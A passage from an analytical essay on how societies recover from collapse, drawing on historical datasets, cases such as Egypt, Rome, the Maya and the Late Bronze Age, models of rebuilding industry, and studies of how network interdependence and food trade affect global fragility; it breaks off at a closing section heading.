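If people learned from hardship, for example by storing more food or using a wider range of land, the barrier in the ball-and-ridge picture could rise after each disturbance. That would be the opposite of the erosion that Scheffer and colleagues inferred from aging states.

Part of the link may be arithmetic, because a population has to recover from one downturn before it can have another. Suppose that two regions each have a new downturn 300 years after recovering from the last. If one takes 100 years to recover and the other takes 700, then over 3,000 years the first has seven or eight downturns and the second has three. The region with more downturns recovers faster, even though neither has become better at recovering. Riris and colleagues also followed populations through time and found the same relationship, which this bias explains less easily. That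 result may partly reflect sampling, however, because later periods usually have more dated samples, and larger samples produce fewer deep dips by chance.

In *The characteristic time scale of cultural evolution* (2024), Tobias Wand and Daniel Hoyer measured social complexity instead of population. Their measure combined features such as government, infrastructure and writing, using Seshat's records for 23 regions. The regions became complex at different dates, so Wand and Hoyer shifted the records in time until they overlapped and fitted one S-shaped curve to all of them. The main period of growth lasted about 2,500 years. The curve was similar when they used only stretches without a major break in culture or institutions.

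The similarity suggests that collapses did not permanently change how most regions developed. A collapse that took two centuries to repair would occupy only 8 percent of the growth period. But the S-shaped curve can only rise and level off, so it cannot represent a collapse. Shifting the records also makes the regions look more alike. The result describes the average direction of change over thousands of years, so some regions could still have suffered long losses.

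### Egypt, Rome and the Maya lowlands

A society can lose much of its population without losing its government, or the reverse. In Bohemia, the population fell by almost half between 1400 and 1526, a period that included the Hussite Wars, but the kingdom survived. In Mexico's Oaxaca Valley, the state centered on Monte Albán broke into 15 to 20 small polities around the tenth century, while the valley's population rose to its highest level yet. Each thing a society lost therefore needs its own recovery date, as three famous collapses show.

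Egypt's government recovered the soonest. Seshat dates the fall of the Old Kingdom to about 2150 BC and the end of the divided period that followed to 2016 BC, a gap of 134 years. Provincial leaders had begun to rebuild their authority after about 25 years. Taagepera, who measured territory, put the gap at about 270 years, so estimates differ even for the clearest case of recovery.

The western Roman Empire never returned. After the last emperor in Italy lost the throne in 476, Germanic kings ruled the former provinces, and no later state has held all of them. Charlemagne became emperor of a large part in 800, but his grandsons divided it within half a century. In the southern Maya lowlands, monument building fell from about 40 a year around 750 to ten by 800 and none by 900, according to Seshat's figures. Kings did not return to most of the great southern cities, but large Maya states formed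 farther north, and a small kingdom in the southern lowlands held out against Spain until 1697.

The order is less clear for population. Later Egyptian texts describe famine and empty land after the Old Kingdom, but their writers had reason to exaggerate the chaos that strong kings had ended. The remains of settlements are too poor to show how many people died, so Egypt may have had few losses to make up. The city of Rome shrank from perhaps a million people to a few tens of thousands, and did not reach a million again until the twentieth century. Western Europe as a whole recovered much sooner, probably by the twelfth century. The population of the Maya city of Copán and its valley fell from about 28,000 in the late eighth century to 15,000 by 900. Much of the southern lowlands then stayed thinly settled for centuries.

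Technology lasted best where ordinary people still had a use for it. Egyptians kept writing, irrigating fields and carving stone throughout the divided period. Later kings built pyramids again, but none as large as the largest at Giza, probably because they commanded less labor or had other priorities. Maya farmers kept growing maize and scribes kept writing books, but carvers stopped recording dates in the long calendar that kings had used on their monuments.

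Roman Britain lost far more. Within decades of the end of Roman rule in the early fifth century, its people had largely stopped using coins, making pottery on a wheel and building in mortared stone. These crafts depended on towns, markets and a paid army, and most took two centuries or more to return. During that time, builders in Constantinople, where the eastern empire survived, put up the vast dome of Hagia Sophia.

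### Collapse or reorganization?

Many archaeologists think "collapse" is the wrong word for most of these events. *Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, responds mainly to Jared Diamond's bestseller *Collapse* (2005), which describes how several societies failed after damaging their environments. McAnany and Yoffee argue that complete collapse was rare. More often, people moved, changed rulers or gave up a resource-intensive way of life, and their descendants are still here. Accounts in which the Maya vanished omit the millions of people who speak Mayan languages today.

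Several entries in CrisisDB support this view. Oaxaca's population grew after its state broke up. When the Andean state of Tiwanaku fell, around the eleventh century, its people moved to better farmland and probably lived without an elite center. Only about 5 percent of the crises in the database included a population collapse.

Diamond replied in a 2010 review that it makes little sense to call a society resilient if most of its people disappeared, or if it lost writing and government for centuries. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins had made a similar case about Rome in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), after other historians had come to describe the end of the western empire as a gradual transformation. He pointed to the poorer pottery, smaller buildings and scarcer coins that followed, which affected farmers as well as aristocrats.

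Some societies nearly disappeared rather than reorganizing. The Illinois Confederation in North America shrank from about 12,000 people in 1680 to about 300 in 1778, after epidemics and wars with Europeans and other Native peoples.

Much of the dispute is about what has to survive for a society to count as resilient. McAnany and Yoffee emphasize peoples and their traditions, while Diamond and Ward-Perkins emphasize population size, institutions and living standards. Under Tainter's definition, which leaves out how well people fared, an event can be both a collapse and a reorganization. The critics are right that historians have often mistaken the end of a government for the end of a people. But the survival of descendants is a very low standard for resilience, since any society would meet it unless everyone died.

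### Is there a recovery rate?

A recovery rate is the chance per year that a society regains what it lost, given that it has not done so yet. To calculate one, researchers would need a list of collapses chosen without regard to what happened next. For each collapse, they would need the level beforehand, the date of the loss and the date of any return to that level. They would also need to include the societies that never recovered and how long each had to do so.

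No existing dataset has all of this. CrisisDB covers each crisis and its immediate aftermath but not the date of recovery. Seshat's *Crisis and Recovery Database* project plans to study recovery in a smaller set of cases. The radiocarbon studies measure only population recovery, and most of their downturns were not collapses. Wand and Hoyer's curve includes no recoveries.

If the recovery rate were constant, the best estimate would be the number of recoveries divided by the total years all the societies spent waiting. The three famous cases illustrate the calculation for recovery of the state. Egypt recovered after 134 years. Western Rome has not recovered in about 1,550 years. The southern Maya lowlands had gone about 800 years without recovering when Spain conquered their last independent kingdom, after which nobody could observe whether they would have recovered on their own. That gives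 one recovery in about 2,480 years, or 0.04 percent a year. Counting Charlemagne's empire as a recovery after 324 years gives two in about 1,260 years, or 0.16 percent a year. Three cases chosen for their fame can't give a usable estimate, but the fourfold difference shows how much the result would depend on the definition of recovery.

A larger sample could at least put an upper limit on the chance of never recovering. Suppose researchers traced all eight or so population collapses in CrisisDB and found that every region eventually regained its population. If the true chance of recovery were r, the chance of all eight recovering would be r⁸, which is below 5 percent only when r is below about 69 percent. Even eight recoveries out of eight would therefore be compatible with almost one collapse in three being permanent.

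The calculation also assumes that each society recovered independently, which was rarely true. Western Europeans regained much of Greek mathematics and medicine from Arabic translations and Byzantine manuscripts, and they could not have done so if every literate society had collapsed at the same time.

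## Whether industrial civilization could be rebuilt after a global collapse

After a global collapse, survivors would have no intact neighboring society to copy. Nobody has observed such a collapse, so any judgment about whether they could rebuild industry has to rest on how industry first arose and what they would have left.

Farming began independently in several regions after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago, which suggests that people take it up fairly readily when the climate allows. Industrialization arguably began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, so there is only one example from which to judge whether it would happen again. This does not show that it is improbable, because British machines reached other countries before those countries had time to invent their own. The economic historian Eric Jones argues that China came close seven centuries earlier,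 under the Northern Song dynasty, when it had blast furnaces, water-powered textile machinery and fast-growing iron production. That growth later stalled, and one success elsewhere is too few to tell whether China was unlucky or lacked something that Britain had.

### Whether anyone would survive

In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez examined whether a global collapse would lead fairly directly to human extinction. Collapse here means that nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, water, power, transport and government, provide little or nothing for more than six months. Rodriguez considered three catastrophes and judged how likely each was to cause extinction within about a generation.

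| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, a more severe nuclear winter, biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez expects many of the initial survivors to starve or die fighting over supplies, which would then last longer for those who remain. Stores and stockpiles would feed billions for several months to a year, and hundreds of millions for perhaps a decade. During this "grace period," people could learn to farm, fish and hunt. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and many of them would not need to learn.

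A group of survivors needs only about 100 to 1,000 people for enough genetic diversity, so humanity would go extinct only if nearly every group failed. If there are n groups and each independently has a probability p of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is pⁿ. Suppose the 800,000 survivors of the third catastrophe live in 80 groups of 10,000. If each group has a 90 percent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 5,000. If each has a 99 percent chance, the chance of extinction rises to 45 percent, though Rodriguez considers 99 percent much too pessimistic for groups of this size.

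The weak point is the assumption of independence, which Rodriguez acknowledges. If there is a probability q that some shared cause kills every group, the chance of extinction becomes

q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

If the chance q that a shared cause kills every group is 5 percent, the chance of extinction is at least 5 percent no matter how many groups there are. The shared cause might be a persistent pathogen, or a climate so harsh that all the survivors crowd into one habitable region. The margin in the third case is also fairly thin. Rodriguez estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 initial survivors, only ten to a hundred times fewer than in that case.

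Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether the mildest case would cause a collapse. One argued that a pandemic that killed half of humanity would not, because it would double the food stocks, good farmland and power plants available per person. Another replied that workers would stay home from essential jobs if they expected the disease to kill half the population. Neither argument gives much reason to expect extinction. Rodriguez's conclusion is plausible for the first two cases but uncertain for the third, which rests on only about an hour of additional research into each question.

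### Fuel and metal

After a global collapse, survivors would have to rebuild with the resources the present civilization left in the ground. Miners take the easiest deposits first, so the remaining ones would be harder to extract. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* compares the problem to an apple tree, where each civilization picks the lowest fruit and the next has to reach higher.

Coal is the most serious case. Britain began with shallow seams, then pumped water out of deeper mines with early steam engines, which wasted most of their fuel. A society with only deep coal would need pumps before it could get the fuel to run them. Oil would be even harder to extract, since many of the remaining fields lie far underground or under the sea. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to restarting civilization called *The Knowledge* (2014), judges that an industrial revolution without coal would be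 very difficult at the least.

Charcoal can replace coal in furnaces and burns hotter, but growing the wood for it takes a great deal of land. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that replacing the coal used in England and Wales with wood would have taken about a third of their land in 1800 and more than all of it by 1850. Wood could therefore support the beginnings of industry but not its later growth. Water and wind power would help. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The American way of life uses about 90,000 per person, but early industry needed far less, so a slower industrial revolution, concentrated near rivers and forests, seems possible.

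In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance of recovering from a collapse at 95 percent or more with today's natural resources, and at less than 90 percent once people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. These figures are his personal judgments, and they imply that losing those fuels would at least double the chance of failure.

Survivors could get metal more easily than the first industrial societies did, by melting down cars, rails and the steel in buildings instead of mining and smelting ore. A reader of Jehn's essay on recovery times, discussed below, adds that some coal deposits are still easy to reach, and points to a fuller discussion by Haydn Belfield (2023) in *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection of studies of past and possible future collapses. Phosphorus, which crops need to grow, is harder to reuse than metal. Much of what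 farmers have spread on their fields has washed into lakes and seas, where it is too dilute to collect. Bones and manure would supply enough for small farms, but not for industrial farming.

### Books, crops and skills

Survivors would know far more than the people who first industrialized, if they could keep that knowledge. Roughly 80,000 of the world's approximately 2.6 million libraries are in very dry countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and books there could last for centuries. Even a little science would help a great deal. People who know that germs cause disease can boil water, wash their hands, and treat diarrhea with sugar, salt and clean water, which would prevent many of the deaths that held back earlier populations.

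*Projections of Earth's technosphere* treats preparing to rebuild as something a society can choose. Its model describes a collapse by the fraction of knowledge, technology and resources that survives and the delay before rebuilding. "Recovery kits" of essential knowledge would raise the surviving fraction, but nobody has measured by how much. The paper also distinguishes factual knowledge from practical skill, and a person can read how to forge a plow without being able to do it.

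Two historical cases suggest that people may be unable to use knowledge that still exists. European builders largely stopped making concrete for more than a thousand years after the fall of Rome, although the Pantheon was still standing and monks kept copying a treatise by the architect Vitruvius that describes the material. In 1845, the Franklin expedition sailed for the Arctic with more than 100 men and ample supplies. All of them died in a region where Inuit hunters knew how to live. Rodriguez, who took the case from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, searched a popular survival handbook for the skills that lost explorers had lacked and found nearly all of them. However, a starving reader might not know what to look for, as Rodriguez did.

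Surviving objects can replace some lost skills. The first accurate metal screws took two or three centuries of gradual improvement, but a machinist with one good salvaged screw can use it to cut others. Survivors would also inherit potatoes, maize and wheat already improved by thousands of years of breeding, while the first farmers had to start with wild grasses. Without artificial fertilizer and pesticides, some modern varieties may yield less than traditional ones, so older varieties in seed banks could be more valuable.

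These advantages would not last. Wooden houses rot within decades, reinforced concrete fails within a few centuries, and most paper outside dry places would be gone long before a recovery that took thousands of years was complete. The shallow coal would still be missing, since coal takes millions of years to form. A slow recovery would therefore be harder than a fast one, because it would face most of the same obstacles with few of these advantages.

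### A changed climate and surviving weapons

Rodriguez cites models of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia in which temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and 5 to 10°C in the Southern, and expects the nuclear winter to last ten years at most. Farming would probably remain possible in parts of the Southern Hemisphere.

Global warming would last much longer. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023) cites an assessment of 16 parts of the climate system that could pass a tipping point. Six of them, including the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, are highly likely to do so at 1.5 to 2°C of warming. Losing the ice sheets would mainly move coastlines, and slowly. A less stable climate might matter more to people trying to farm, because farming first spread in the unusually steady conditions of the past 11,700 years.

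MacAskill doubts that warming could cause a collapse directly. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), he argues that farming would suffer in the tropics, but temperate regions would do better and frozen land would thaw farther north. He also expects richer countries to adapt to the heat. His argument is reasonable for today's world, but after a collapse there would be no rich countries to adapt and little trade to move food from good harvests to bad ones, so the same warming would do more harm to a society trying to rebuild than to the one that caused it.

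Weapons would survive too. Rodriguez thinks it unlikely that people who could barely feed themselves would manage to use nuclear or biological weapons, or that such weapons could reach scattered groups without modern transport. One commenter replied that survivors might get an arsenal working before they restored treaties, chains of command or law and order, and that a war that had killed billions would leave many people wanting revenge. A partial collapse would be worse, since more of the equipment would still work. Nuclear warheads deteriorate without maintenance, partly because many contain tritium, half of which decays about every 12 years, so the danger from existing warheads is probably greatest in the first decades. Rodriguez's estimates mostly leave out a second catastrophe of this kind, so the total risk of extinction after a collapse must be higher than those estimates.

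### How long it might take

*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) estimates that going from hunting and gathering to modern industry would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. This estimate is the sum of the durations of three stages.

| Stage | Typical time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | 2,000 years | Early farming in the Near East; recoveries from prehistoric population declines |
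| Early farming to a complex preindustrial state | 2,500 years | Wand and Hoyer's growth curve |
| Preindustrial state to industry | 500 years | Decline in the share of workers in farming since about 1500 |

To get the range, Jehn gave each stage a spread of possible durations and drew random values from all three. The first stage is the least certain. The more relevant evidence for it comes from the Near East, where about 2,000 years separated the first attempts at farming from established agriculture. Most of the prehistoric declines that Riris and colleagues studied took only 100 to 500 years to reverse, but those societies were regaining lost population rather than developing agriculture. No single society went through all three stages at these speeds, so the total combines typical cases.

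The estimate of 5,000 years for industry to recover assumes that it does recover, and gives no probability of that. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, long enough to industrialize forty times in a row at that pace, but it has happened only once. Jehn concludes that the first step may be unlikely to happen again, unless an unsuitable climate delayed it the first time. The second step seems more likely to recur, since complex states arose separately in China, Europe and the Americas. Jehn is unsure about the third. Overall, Jehn considers a return to preindustrial technology likely if the collapse has not ruined the environment, but anything beyond that quite uncertain.

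The estimate also omits any wait before a stage begins. If a preindustrial world had a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of starting to industrialize, the average wait would be 5,000 years, which would double the total.

Other starting points give much shorter times. Survivors who kept farming would skip the first stage, leaving about 3,000 years, and those who kept a preindustrial state would need about 500. China reduced the share of its workers in farming from about 80 percent to 25 percent in 50 years, using technology that other countries had already developed. Ladish (2020) expects full recovery to take between a few decades and a couple of hundred years, and considers functioning states more important to recovery than archives of information. This conflicts with Jehn's figure less than it seems to, because a state that still has engineers, tax collectors and repair shops does not have to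 repeat history from the beginning. The greatest uncertainty about timing is therefore how severe the collapse would be.

### More than one collapse

A civilization that rebuilds its industry can also rebuild its weapons, and may collapse again. If people have the same probability r of recovering industrial technology after each collapse, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that they recover from all n collapses is rⁿ.

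| Chance of recovery, r | 1 collapse | 5 collapses | 10 collapses | 50 collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 17% | 3% | almost 0 |

If each cycle of collapse and recovery lasted 5,000 years, a million years would contain about 200 of them. Even with a 99 percent chance of rebuilding industry each time, the chance of recovering from all 200 collapses is only about 13 percent. Bostrom's recurrent collapse could continue forever only if the chance of failure fell quickly enough from one cycle to the next. Failure to rebuild industry would not have to mean extinction, since people might go on farming with simple tools for as long as the planet remained habitable.

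A fuller model, known as a Markov chain, divides history into stages and gives each move between them a fixed probability. The stages are a struggle for survival, preindustrial society, early industry, and a "time of perils" in which civilization has technology that could destroy it. From there it may collapse to an earlier stage, go extinct, or settle other planets and eventually other star systems, which counts as lasting safety in the model.

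Suppose that a civilization in the time of perils has a 50 percent chance of reaching safety, a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 40 percent chance of collapse. Let V be its overall chance of eventually reaching safety. After a collapse, that chance is r × V, so

V = 0.5 + 0.4 × r × V

V = 0.5/(1 − 0.4r)

If r is 90 percent, V, the chance of reaching safety, is 78 percent before a collapse and 70 percent just after one. The collapse lowers V by about 8 points, one-tenth of the 78 that extinction would remove. In this version of the model, that ratio is 1 − r whatever the other probabilities are, so with r at 50 percent, a collapse would reduce V by half as much as extinction would.

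This simple version assumes that every civilization has the same prospects as the last. A second version lets them worsen as each one uses up resources. If r starts at 90 percent and drops by ten points after every collapse, the chance of recovering from five in a row is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 15 percent

compared with 59 percent if r had stayed at 90. Prospects could also improve if survivors learned to handle dangerous technology more carefully, but nobody knows how large either effect would be. A third version follows the time of perils year by year, so that smaller setbacks matter as well. With a 0.2 percent annual risk of collapse, a depression that delayed progress by ten years would add about two percentage points to the total risk.

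What is worth protecting depends on which of the first two versions is right. If r stays constant, a small increase in the chance of recovery is worth the same after every collapse. If r falls because resources run out, humanity has only a few attempts at recovery, and leaving coal in the ground becomes more valuable. In that case, a nuclear war that burned cities, libraries and stockpiles would also do more long-term harm than a pandemic that killed as many people but left everything standing.

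## Whether global interconnection changes the historical rates

Past societies that collapsed could often recover with help from neighbors that had not. Today nearly all societies belong to one system of trade, finance and travel, so the historical rates could be too high or too low for the present. These connections bring help, goods and knowledge to places in trouble, which should make individual collapses rarer. But they also spread shortages, bad debts and disease, which should make simultaneous collapses more common.

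### Ten societies and one shock

Suppose ten societies each have a 10 percent chance of collapsing in a given century. If their risks are independent, the chance that all ten collapse in the same century is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now suppose a tenth of each society's risk comes from a single shock that would cause all ten to collapse. That shock has a 1 percent chance of occurring in a century, so the chance that all ten collapse is about 1 percent, or 100 million times as high as before. Each society's risk is still 10 percent, so the average number of collapses is still one per century.

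A historian would have trouble telling whether societies were independent or shared the shock, because the chance of a century with no collapses is 35 percent if they are independent and 38 percent if they share it. Even a 5,000-year record has a 60 percent chance of containing no shared shock.

The example so far includes only the harm that links do. Suppose instead that ten independent societies start trading, and that help from trading partners halves each one's separate risk to 5 percent, but trade also creates the 1 percent risk of a shared collapse. Each society's total risk falls from 10 percent to about 6 percent, but the chance that all ten collapse together rises from one in ten billion to 1 percent.

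Societies can also share a shock without trading with each other. Davies (2024), in *From Regions to the World*, describes a huge volcanic eruption in 536 that dimmed the sun for almost two years, followed in 541 by the plague of Justinian. Both disasters struck the East Roman and Sasanian empires. The cooling would have reached them even without contact, but the plague needed travelers to spread. Davies argues that a truly global crisis is less likely than the regional crises of the past but would be more severe, with little prospect of recovery.

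### The Late Bronze Age collapse

The most famous case of linked societies failing together happened around the eastern Mediterranean in about 1200 BC. Egypt, Assyria, Babylonia, the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey, the Mycenaean kingdoms of Greece, and the cities of Cyprus and the Levant had traded and exchanged envoys for centuries. They made bronze from copper, much of it Cypriot, and tin from as far away as Central Asia. *Are civilizations destined to collapse?* (Linkov, Galaitsi and colleagues, 2024) counts at least 175 known or inferred exchanges among 28 polities, including royal marriages and military aid. In the late thirteenth century BC, the pharaoh Merneptah also recorded sending grain to keep the Hittites alive.

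The history blog *Collections* (2026) places the wave of destruction between about 1220 and 1170 BC. The Hittite Empire broke up, and the trading city of Ugarit, on the Syrian coast, never recovered. *Navigating the precipice* (Galaitsi, Trump and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Greece, people built no new palaces and the office of supreme king disappeared.

Other members of the network survived, and some prospered. In *After 1177 BC*, the archaeologist Eric Cline follows eight societies through the aftermath. *Resilience and Rebirth*, an excerpt from the book (Cline 2024), gives the Hittites and Mycenaeans as examples of almost complete collapse, and the Assyrians and Babylonians as examples of resilience. Egypt lost territory and trading partners but kept its kings. According to The Past's review of the book, drought, famine and plague later hit the Assyrians, who took two centuries to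 recover, and the Babylonians took longer. Meanwhile, the Phoenicians won control of the Mediterranean trade routes, and the Cypriots exported iron goods. Some members of a linked region can therefore gain from the fall of others during a general crisis.

Scholars dispute the scale of the destruction. The archaeologist Jesse Millek checked 153 destructions that scholars had placed around 1200 BC and rejected 94 of them. Some were misdated, some were merely assumed, and some had no support in the excavation reports. Nobody doubts that the Hittite state and the Greek palaces ended, but the belief that the whole region burned comes partly from scholars repeating one another.

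The cause is harder still to settle, because the cities ended in different ways. Enemies attacked Ugarit. The Hittites abandoned their capital, Hattusa, before anyone destroyed it. At Hazor, in Canaan, only the elite quarters burned, which may mean that the city's own people set the fire. The climate also became colder and drier across much of the region, and a long drought could have weakened many states at once, even if trouble in one did not spread to the others. Archaeologists would need to know which city fell first to tell a shared shock from a chain reaction, and they cannot date the destructions that closely. The distinction matters because cutting links between states can stop a chain reaction, but in a drought it would also have stopped Merneptah's grain shipments.

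Linkov and colleagues built a model to see whether a chain reaction was possible. Its ten members are nine regions and the city of Ugarit, joined by political and commercial links. A member fails if it has fewer than two political links to surviving members or keeps less than a third of its trade links. The researchers removed every combination of one to four members and followed the consequences.

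Removing any single member brought down at most one other. Of the 45 possible pairs, removing 27 did no further damage and removing 15 brought down at most two other members. But removing the Hittites together with either Egypt or Ugarit brought down the whole network. When the Hittites and Ugarit were removed, western Anatolia, Cyprus and Canaan failed first, followed by Greece and Crete, then Egypt, and finally Assyria and Babylonia.

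This sequence involves far more collapse than actually occurred. Linkov and colleagues reject the scenario that begins with Egypt's fall because Egypt survived, yet the scenario they accept ends with Egypt's fall and also destroys Assyria, Babylonia and Cyprus. They find some support for it in the order of events, since three of the states that actually survived are the last to fail in the model.

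Much of the result also depends on the model's thresholds. When the researchers required only one political link for survival, the network was too robust. When they required three, it collapsed without a shock, so they settled on two. The model shows that a network can survive any single loss and still collapse after two together, but it can't show that the Bronze Age network behaved this way.

### Networks that depend on one another

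A more general theory of such failures comes from physics. Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity, so a fault in either network can damage the other. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) calculates how much damage such a pair of networks can take. It appeared in *Nature* in 2010, and many later claims about fragile infrastructure are based on it.

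In this model, each of two networks consists of many randomly connected nodes, and every node depends on one partner in the other network. When some nodes in the first network fail, their partners in the second fail too. Any node cut off from the main cluster of its own network then stops working, which disables its partner. This process repeats until the failures stop or no working nodes are left.

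Let a be the average number of links per node within each network. The main cluster survives only if the share of nodes left after the initial damage is above

1/a for a single network

2.4554/a for two interdependent networks

With four links per node, a single network keeps a main cluster until it has lost 75 percent of its nodes, while the interdependent pair collapses after losing 39 percent. The single network's main cluster shrinks gradually to nothing, but the pair's cluster still contains about 31 percent of all nodes at the threshold, and slightly more damage destroys it entirely.

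"Interconnected" can mean two things, which have opposite effects in the formulas. More links within a network make it stronger, since a larger a lowers both thresholds, and a pair with ten links per node can take as much damage as a single network with four. Dependence between networks weakens both. An essay by Kemp in Aeon cites this work as evidence that interconnected networks are more prone to random failure than isolated ones. That is right if "interconnected" means dependent on each other, but would be wrong if it meant having more links. A country that buys wheat from ten suppliers instead of two has more links and depends less on each supplier.

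The model also omits repairs and backups, which make real systems more resilient. A hospital with a generator, for example, does not close as soon as the power fails. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin later found that if few enough nodes depend on the other network, the collapse is gradual rather than sudden. The model therefore gives a good reason to look for hidden dependence, but its thresholds do not apply directly to the world economy.

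### Food trade as a test

Trade lets a country with a failed harvest buy food from countries with good ones. *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) examined harvests from 1961 to 2023. A typical country's production was down about 30 percent in its worst year, but global falls of more than 5 percent were rare.

This protection has a limit. Suppose that n countries of equal size each have harvests with a standard deviation of σ, and that any two harvests have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the total, as a share of its average, is

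σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the harvests of 100 countries each have a standard deviation of 10 percent, the total harvest has a standard deviation of 1 percent when the harvests are independent and 3.3 percent when their correlation is 0.1. Adding more countries reduces only the risk that they do not share.

Trade also creates dependence. *Diversification of global food trade partners increased inequalities* (Fosch, Aleta and colleagues, 2026) found that countries' reliance on imports to meet food demand rose from 23 percent in 1986 to 40 percent in 2022. The study also simulated, for each year, the effects of one country losing its entire production of a type of food. In the simulation, that country keeps its exports at home to fill the gap, which leaves its customers short, and they hold back exports in turn. Poorer customers are more likely to lose their supplies first, because richer ones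 can outbid them.

The researchers counted a country as disrupted if a shock left it short by more than 1 percent of its demand. The largest 5 percent of grain cascades each disrupted at least 20 percent of countries in 2022, compared with at least 4 percent in the 1980s. But the grain trade also became less dependent on one supplier. In 1986, a shock in the United States disrupted about a third of all countries, far more than a shock anywhere else. By 2022, no exporter stood out in this way. The supply of animal and vegetable fats became more concentrated as palm oil spread, and a shock in Indonesia or Malaysia now disrupts 50 to 63 percent of countries.

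These cascades spread widely but may be mild, since a shortfall of 1 percent is not a famine. India keeps grain stocks equal to about 14 percent of its yearly demand, and Fosch and colleagues estimate that a reserve of about 5 percent would protect it from half the shocks that now disrupt it. The simulation also leaves out new suppliers and changes in diet, so they describe it as a stress test, not a forecast.

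Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a partial test of the real food trade network. According to *The Global Food Trade Network as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), trade rapidly rerouted and the network did not break apart, but the change was very expensive. Drought and the aftermath of the pandemic made matters worse. Cereal prices rose by up to 70 percent, and the number of people facing acute food insecurity increased from 193 million in 2021 to nearly 258 million in 2022.

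Adjusting trade and production after a shock can keep the global food system going while pushing the poorest countries closer to collapse. *Adaptive Shock Compensation in the Multi-layer Network of Global Food Production* (2024) models countries that replace lost supplies in this way. In the model, these adjustments greatly reduced the world's total loss of wheat after a shock to Ukraine. The most developed countries lost 14.2 percent less food on average than they would have without the adjustments, but the least developed lost 4.8 percent more.

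*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) simulates trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which supply about 60 percent of the world's calories. In one scenario, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan puts 37 million tons of soot into the atmosphere, and most countries lose 50 to 100 percent of their imports of these crops. In another, a solar storm, cyberattack or extreme pandemic disables industry worldwide, leaving farmers without fuel, fertilizer and pesticides, and most countries lose 25 to 50 percent of these imports. The soot does more damage because it hits the large northern exporters hardest, leaving Australia as the only major exporter of wheat.

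Removing countries at random weakened the network slowly, but removing the top 10 to 20 percent of exporters made it collapse.

Actual import losses could be larger, because in the model a country that loses 30 percent of its harvest cuts its exports by only 30 percent. After the same loss, a country that normally exports 40 percent of its crop would have to cut exports by 75 percent to feed its own people as before. On the other hand, the model includes no emergency foods or switches to hardier crops.

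Trade is responsible for only part of this damage. The soot ruins harvests whether or not countries trade, and without trade, Australian wheat could not reach hungry countries. Trade contributed to the damage earlier, when it allowed populations to grow beyond what their own land could feed.

### Shocks that arrive together

The financial crisis of 2008 began with bad mortgages in the United States and spread through banks that had bought them or lent to one another. The volume of world trade fell by about 12 percent in 2009. The rescue relied on the same financial links, as the US Federal Reserve lent dollars to other central banks, which passed them on to banks in their own countries. Trade regained its earlier level within about two years. Some countries did much worse, including Greece, which lost about a quarter of its output and had not regained it a decade later.

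COVID-19 spread along travel routes and shut down most of the world's economies in the same months. World output fell by about 3 percent in 2020 but passed its 2019 level the next year. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. Scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and by December several countries were vaccinating people. Global connections therefore spread both the disease and the means of controlling it, though the disease spread much faster.

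World output and trade recovered from both crises, as they would in a metastable system. The crises are weaker evidence of how large a shock the system could survive, because COVID-19 killed roughly 0.2 percent of humanity and the world's main supplies of food, water and power did not fail in either crisis.

Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2015) use the 2008 crisis to illustrate what they call synchronous failure. In their account, stresses build slowly in several systems, such as energy, food and finance, until each is close to a sudden change. When these changes happen together, they reinforce one another and produce a much larger crisis. The researchers expect synchronous failure to become more common because economic activity is growing relative to the planet's resources, connections are becoming denser and faster, and technologies and institutions are becoming more alike.

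Simulations of food trade give only weak support to the idea that simultaneous shocks reinforce each other. *Adaptive Shock Compensation* combines a loss of Ukrainian wheat with a loss of Indian rice and finds slightly more damage than the two losses cause separately. In the simulations of Jehn and colleagues, nuclear winter and the loss of industry together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects, because a country that has already lost most of its harvest has little more to lose. However, neither model includes finance, energy or politics, and Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect shocks to reinforce each other most between such systems.

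Manheim's fragile world hypothesis adds a reason fragility might keep growing. Spare capacity costs money, so a company that keeps no reserves can undercut one that does. The company keeps the savings, while everyone shares the damage if the system fails. The ten trading societies above face a similar problem, since each gains by joining even though joining creates the risk of a shared collapse. But this does not make fragility inevitable. India pays for its grain reserve, and the grain trade became less dependent on the United States while growing more complex. Governments can also require reserves, as they have for banks. The hypothesis is more convincing as a description of what competition tends to produce than as a law of technological progress.

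### Kemp's case for a worse collapse

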